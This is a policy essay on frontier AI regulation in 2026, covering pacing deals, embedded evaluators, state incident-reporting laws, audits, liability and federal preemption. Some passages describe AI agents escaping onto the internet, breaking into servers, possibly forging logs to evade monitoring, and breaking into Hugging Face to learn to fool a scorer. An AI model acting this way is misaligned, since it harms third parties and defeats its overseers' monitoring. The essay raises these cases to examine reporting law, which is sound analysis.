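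Rivals can agree on a hotline long before they agree on limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on theirs in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and a treaty banning most nuclear tests followed within two months. But they didn't sign their first agreement to limit long-range missiles until 1972. By then satellites could count missile silos, but a limit on improvements to algorithms couldn't be checked the same way.

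### Checking that everyone complies

In Gan's model, each company would gain by breaking a joint limit, but an evaluator inside the company has some chance of noticing. A large training run occupies whole data centres for weeks and dozens of staff know about it, so an evaluator is much more likely to notice it than a few researchers testing a better algorithm.

Amodei took the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside large banks, with mixed results. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them fast enough. Bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas the AI evaluators of 2026 work inside companies at the companies' invitation.

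By the end of November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz writes that the companies were not giving evaluators fully "employee-like" access, in order to protect trade secrets. The evaluators can still be useful, but a company that decides what they may see can also hide a breach.

Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining shows how hard it is to verify that a laboratory has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It still concludes that there was a delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of "more than a month" in the document it filed on 26 October before selling shares, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law may therefore have done more to make the claim credible than any arrangement for AI safety.

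The 14-day wait is harder to check because Anthropic exempts safety research, and the same experiment can make a model both safer and more useful. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for instance, does both. An evaluator could see from computer records that someone had used the new model, but would then have to judge why.

### The critics

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect their own position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But he notes that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules written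 for companies with large legal teams would let those companies shut out newcomers. He also asked who would restrain the officials with the power to switch AI off.

A limit's design determines whether it protects the leaders. If every company must wait 90 days between generations, the leader keeps its lead. If no company may go below a log-perplexity of 0.72, a leader at 0.74 must soon stop while a follower at 0.80 catches up. OpenAI, which has some of the strongest models, would therefore give up some of its advantage under the kind of limit Pachocki proposed. The charge of self-interest is more plausible for a waiting period, and it also applies to any scheme so expensive to obey that new companies can't enter.

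Others object that slowing down would delay great benefits, and Amodei takes this seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 9.7 million people died of cancer in 2022, so if AI would otherwise cure every cancer, a year's delay could lead to nearly that many deaths. A disaster that killed everyone would kill more than 8 billion people. On this simple count, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of such a disaster by more than about 0.12 percentage points. The same delay would not be worth it to prevent a disaster that killed one million, even if it were certain to work. The case for a long slowdown therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst accidents could be. A delay would also probably lead to fewer deaths than this count assumes, since doctors and researchers could go on using existing models.

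A third group thinks pacing is far too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Davidmanheim would stop all training until there are agreed rules. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that this is an argument only against a pause by America alone, and that Amodei should say whether he would support one that included China. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would discover this in time.

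### What was in place by early December

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Does it limit pace? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to them and had let evaluators in, with incomplete access | No |
| White House Accord | Six companies had signed; voluntary, without penalties | No |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic alone was trying it | Slightly, at one company |
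| 60 to 90-day wait | A proposal for a law | It would |
| Common limits on perplexity | A proposal without a figure, a milestone or a verifier | It would |
| US–China incident channel and dialogue | Announced in September | No |

No two rivals are known to have agreed to limit their pace. OpenAI's decision to publish its scores came closest to providing a shared measure, but on 30 November Mowshowitz was still calling on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. Amodei gave OpenAI credit for the measure, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, but Anthropic had said it preferred to test what models can do. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would delay pretraining again if its safeguards were not ready. It planned to decide in January, without knowing whether its rivals would also wait.

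## Laws on incident reporting, audits and liability

A law applies to every competitor, so it could spare Anthropic from having to guess what its rivals will do. No American state limits how fast a company may develop AI, but three have passed laws that make rushing riskier for companies, mainly by requiring them to report accidents and publish their safety rules.

California passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in 2025. New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers the same companies if they offer their models in the EU.

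| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Same | Same | General-purpose models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Revenue over $500 million a year | Same | Same | Any size |
| What they must report | Critical safety incidents | Same | Same | Serious incidents |
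| How fast | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| If someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who checks | State emergency office | Office in the financial regulator | State agency, attorney general and a yearly outside auditor | The EU's AI Office, which can test models itself |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
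| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |

All three states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or help cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This threshold is much lower than that of OpenAI's framework, which starts at thousands of casualties.

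The state laws also require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. States can fine a company that breaks its framework, so promises that were voluntary in 2023 now have some legal force. But the company still writes the framework and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The risk of a fine also gives the company a reason to promise little.

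The state fines are tiny for the leading AI companies. At its July 2026 rate of sales, Anthropic takes in $1 million every eight minutes. By contrast, the EU could fine it up to nearly $2 billion. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical incidents, but the penalties for not reporting apply only to companies above the $500 million threshold.

States can also use other laws. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek only fines, but in his November suit against OpenAI he also seeks an injunction and abatement, a court order to remove a hazard.

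### A break-in that hurts nobody

Suppose an American company is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased agent. The agent gets onto the internet, breaks into another company's server and copies some private code. Nobody is hurt, and the repairs cost $2 million. The three states share a four-part definition of a critical safety incident.

| Type of critical safety incident | Does the break-in count? |
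|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No, because $2 million is far below $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Only if the agent deceived the developer |

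If the agent only used a network connection that somebody had forgotten to close, the company would not have to report the break-in in any of the three states. If the agent also forged its activity logs to hide from the company's monitoring, the last part of the definition might apply. That part excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, but a hacking test probably isn't one. The company would still have to judge whether the behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and could decide that it didn't if it wanted to avoid reporting. If the behaviour did show such a risk, California would require a report within 15 days. From January 2027, New York and Illinois would require one within 72 hours.

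In Europe, whether the company must report the incident depends on whether the model is already on the market. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the company would probably not have to report this agent. If it were testing a model it already sold in Europe, the Act would require it to report serious harm to property, and it is debatable whether $2 million of repairs qualifies. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, goes further and calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

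Ordinary data-breach laws might also apply if the agent took personal information, but they would mostly require the hacked company to warn its customers. They wouldn't make the AI developer explain why its agent escaped.

The Hugging Face attack is a harder case than this one. The agents broke in partly to learn how to fool OpenAI's automatic scorer, and lawyers could argue over whether such a scorer counts as a developer's "controls or monitoring".

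### Near misses and unreleased models

Legislators created part of this gap on purpose. A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists amendments that limited some types of incident to those that actually cause harm. New York's original text was broader. According to the National Law Review, reportable incidents included the escape of model weights and a critical failure of technical controls. The event had to show an increased risk of critical harm but didn't have to cause any, so the break-in above could well have qualified.

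A broader reporting duty might have helped in 2026. If the law had covered OpenAI's first sighting of agents on the internet, around 26 May, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report to the state by about 29 May, and a 15-day deadline by 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. State officials could not have stopped the tests under these laws, but they could have asked what OpenAI was doing about the problem.

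The main objection to requiring incident reports is that companies would overwhelm regulators with trivial ones. California alleges about 80 losses of control at OpenAI, which would be a manageable number to report. That number would grow as the use of agents grows, and a vague definition of a reportable incident would produce many more reports.

A company may also fear the consequences of reporting. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but none guarantees that prompt reporting will protect a company from penalties or lawsuits. Pilots who report their own honest mistakes get much better protection. If not reporting risks a $1 million fine and reporting risks a $50 million lawsuit, the company's lawyers may advise it to interpret the definition of an incident narrowly.

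The laws also require companies to disclose little about models they use only internally. A company has to publish a transparency report only when it releases a model, so the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would not have needed one. Large developers have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, though in California they can choose a different reasonable schedule. They carry out the assessments and write the summaries themselves.

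### Outside audits

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has such a rule. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may restrict copying and note-taking. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

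An auditor under the Illinois law checks whether the company has followed the required procedures, including its own framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass while building a dangerous model. A yearly audit may also come too late, because a company that finishes a new model every four months would finish three between audits.

The company still chooses and pays its auditor, so the auditor has a reason to please it. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than those under the usual arrangement to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted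 less. AI audits require more judgement than pollution readings do, so an auditor has more room to favour the client.

According to a July 2025 California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 required annual audits, but only from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors through which people could report misconduct. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. That defence would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

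### Protection for whistleblowers

Reports and audits depend largely on what a company chooses to record, and its staff may know more. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

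If an employee sues and shows that speaking up probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps the employee because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The California Assembly analysis records that an amendment removed contractors, who do some of the industry's testing. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report lawbreaking, but a dangerous test may not break any law. SB 53 also does not protect the disclosures that more than two dozen people made to Axios in November, because reporters are not among the permitted recipients.

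Illinois has similar protection for whistleblowers. New York's original act barred retaliation against employees who reported serious risks, but the amended version has no whistleblower section. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### Who pays for a disaster

Liability makes a company pay for harm and lets it find the cheapest way to prevent that harm, whereas the duties above tell it what to do. Liability is attractive when the company knows far more about its models than any official does. The families suing over ChatGPT are already relying on it.

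The usual rule is negligence, under which a company pays for harm it caused only if it failed to take reasonable care. To show that, the victim has to prove what a reasonable AI company would have done, which is hard when the whole industry may be doing too little. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it took reasonable care, so the victim doesn't need that proof.

Both rules deter too little when the damage could exceed what the company can pay, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A safeguard that removes this risk would prevent $1 billion a year in expected damage and cost the company $300 million a year, mostly in sales lost to faster rivals. But the company can lose only the $100 billion it owns, so the safeguard would save it just $100 million a year in expected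 losses, and the company doesn't adopt it.

Compulsory insurance could change this, provided the insurer lowers the premium when the company adds the safeguard. The table assumes that it does.

| Compulsory cover | Expected annual saving to the company from the safeguard | Does it pay the $300 million? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | No |
| $16 billion | $116 million | No |
| $300 billion | $400 million | Yes |
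| $900 billion | $1 billion | Yes |

The second row uses roughly the amount of insurance cover available for an American nuclear accident. That much cover would barely affect the company's decision, so requiring insurance does little to prevent the largest disasters unless somebody can supply far more cover. Insurance can do more about accidents that cause billions in damage, and it also guarantees that their victims are compensated.

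The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposed charging companies extra for near misses, to make up for the damages they couldn't pay after a disaster. In the same example, suppose the company also has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a small accident through the same fault, so that 100 small accidents happen for every disaster. A court could add $9 billion in punitive damages to each small accident, which is one-hundredth of the $900 billion the company could never pay. If the safeguard prevents both kinds of accident, it saves the company an average of $900 million a year in punitive damages and $100 million in disaster losses. Together these equal the full $1 billion cost of the risk, so the company would buy the safeguard.

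The figures in this example are invented, and in a real case nobody would know how many small accidents happen for every disaster. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the Supreme Court has discouraged awards of more than nine times the actual harm. Weil's proposal would therefore probably need legislation. It would also make reporting a near miss far more expensive, whereas aviation encourages pilots to report by reducing the penalties they face.

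### Proposals for strict liability and insurance

The EU has gone furthest towards strict liability. Under its new Product Liability Directive, software counts as a product. Victims don't have to prove that the maker was careless, but they must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The rules apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, so a company such as Hugging Face could not sue under them.

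American proposals are at an earlier stage. In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers. A Rhode Island bill from the same year would make developers of advanced models liable for some injuries to non-users, even if the developers had been careful. More recently, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked for AI liability rules and mandatory incident reports, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

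One objection to strict liability is that a general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer can't foresee or control them all. This objection is more persuasive when a customer misuses a model than when a developer's own test agents break into another company's systems. Strict liability would be especially hard on open-weight developers, who can't withdraw a model after someone discovers a fault. Critics also worry that unlimited liability would scare off small companies and leave the market to those rich enough to survive a lawsuit.

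One practical objection to compulsory insurance is that insurers set prices from past losses, and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe for them to study. Another is that one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. If no insurer will offer the required cover, the requirement amounts to a ban. Some people would welcome a ban on the riskiest models, but legislators ought to make that decision openly and not leave it to insurers.

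### Power to stop a release

From January 2027, large developers in New York must file a disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Illinois has a similar rule. Each is a registration requirement rather than a licence, since neither state requires evidence that the model is safe.

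New York nearly enacted a stricter law. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that they themselves found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final act has no such ban. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original maximum penalties as $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, ten times those in the final act.

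The European Commission has more power. Since August 2026 it has been able to make developers restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine those that refuse. But these powers apply to models already on the market.

The Leadership Now Project also wants the US government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. This could prevent harm that no company could afford to pay for. It would also slow every competitor that failed the same test, so a careful company would lose less by waiting. But officials may misjudge a model or use the power for political ends. A published standard and quick court appeals would reduce those risks but not remove them.

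### The case against regulating now

Industry groups say that state AI laws cost too much. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, of which legislatures enacted 131 in 2025 alone, so it doesn't isolate the cost of the three frontier laws.

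Others say it is too early to write rules for a technology that changes so quickly. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state's House, answered that governments had responded to the risks of cars, electricity and air travel with safeguards instead of bans, according to the Daily Herald. Many of those safeguards, however, came after people had died. Early rules can be wrong, and California allows for this by requiring a state department to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year.

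The worry that costly rules shut out newcomers applies to audits too. If an audit cost $5 million a year, it would take 1 per cent of the revenue of a company with $500 million in sales but less than 0.01 per cent of Anthropic's. The state laws reduce this problem by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from most duties. But small companies can also build dangerous models, and the California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that this might require further laws.

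State laws on frontier models are fairly uniform so far, despite the final complaint, that companies will face a patchwork of 50 different laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says California, New York and Illinois use the same core template. All three also provide for companies to meet state duties by following an equivalent federal standard, if one exists. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that in a December debate, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave conflicting rules on online age checks as an example of the patchwork problem. Those conflicts are real, but frontier safety laws didn't cause them.

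### Washington against the states

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws (preemption), but it has not done so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with AI laws the administration considered onerous.

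An executive order can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued. But federal pressure can still influence states. In Utah, a frontier safety bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

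Debate in Congress has shifted from whether to regulate frontier AI to whether a federal law should replace stricter state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft in June. That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze on state laws. Fiefia, one of the signers, said in the December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

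In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers nationwide to adopt risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with more duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in those areas. The House did not vote on it that summer. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

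Trahan has since proposed a federal minimum instead, which would leave stricter state laws in force. For example, if the federal deadline for reporting an incident were five days, it would replace California's 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour one. Whole laws would be harder to compare, since one might require faster reports and another better audits. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, Trahan's version would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI that helps build its successors. That could cover some of the internal work that the state laws hardly cover.

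Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That makes a federal law more likely, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. By the end of November, Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and Trahan had not published the full text.
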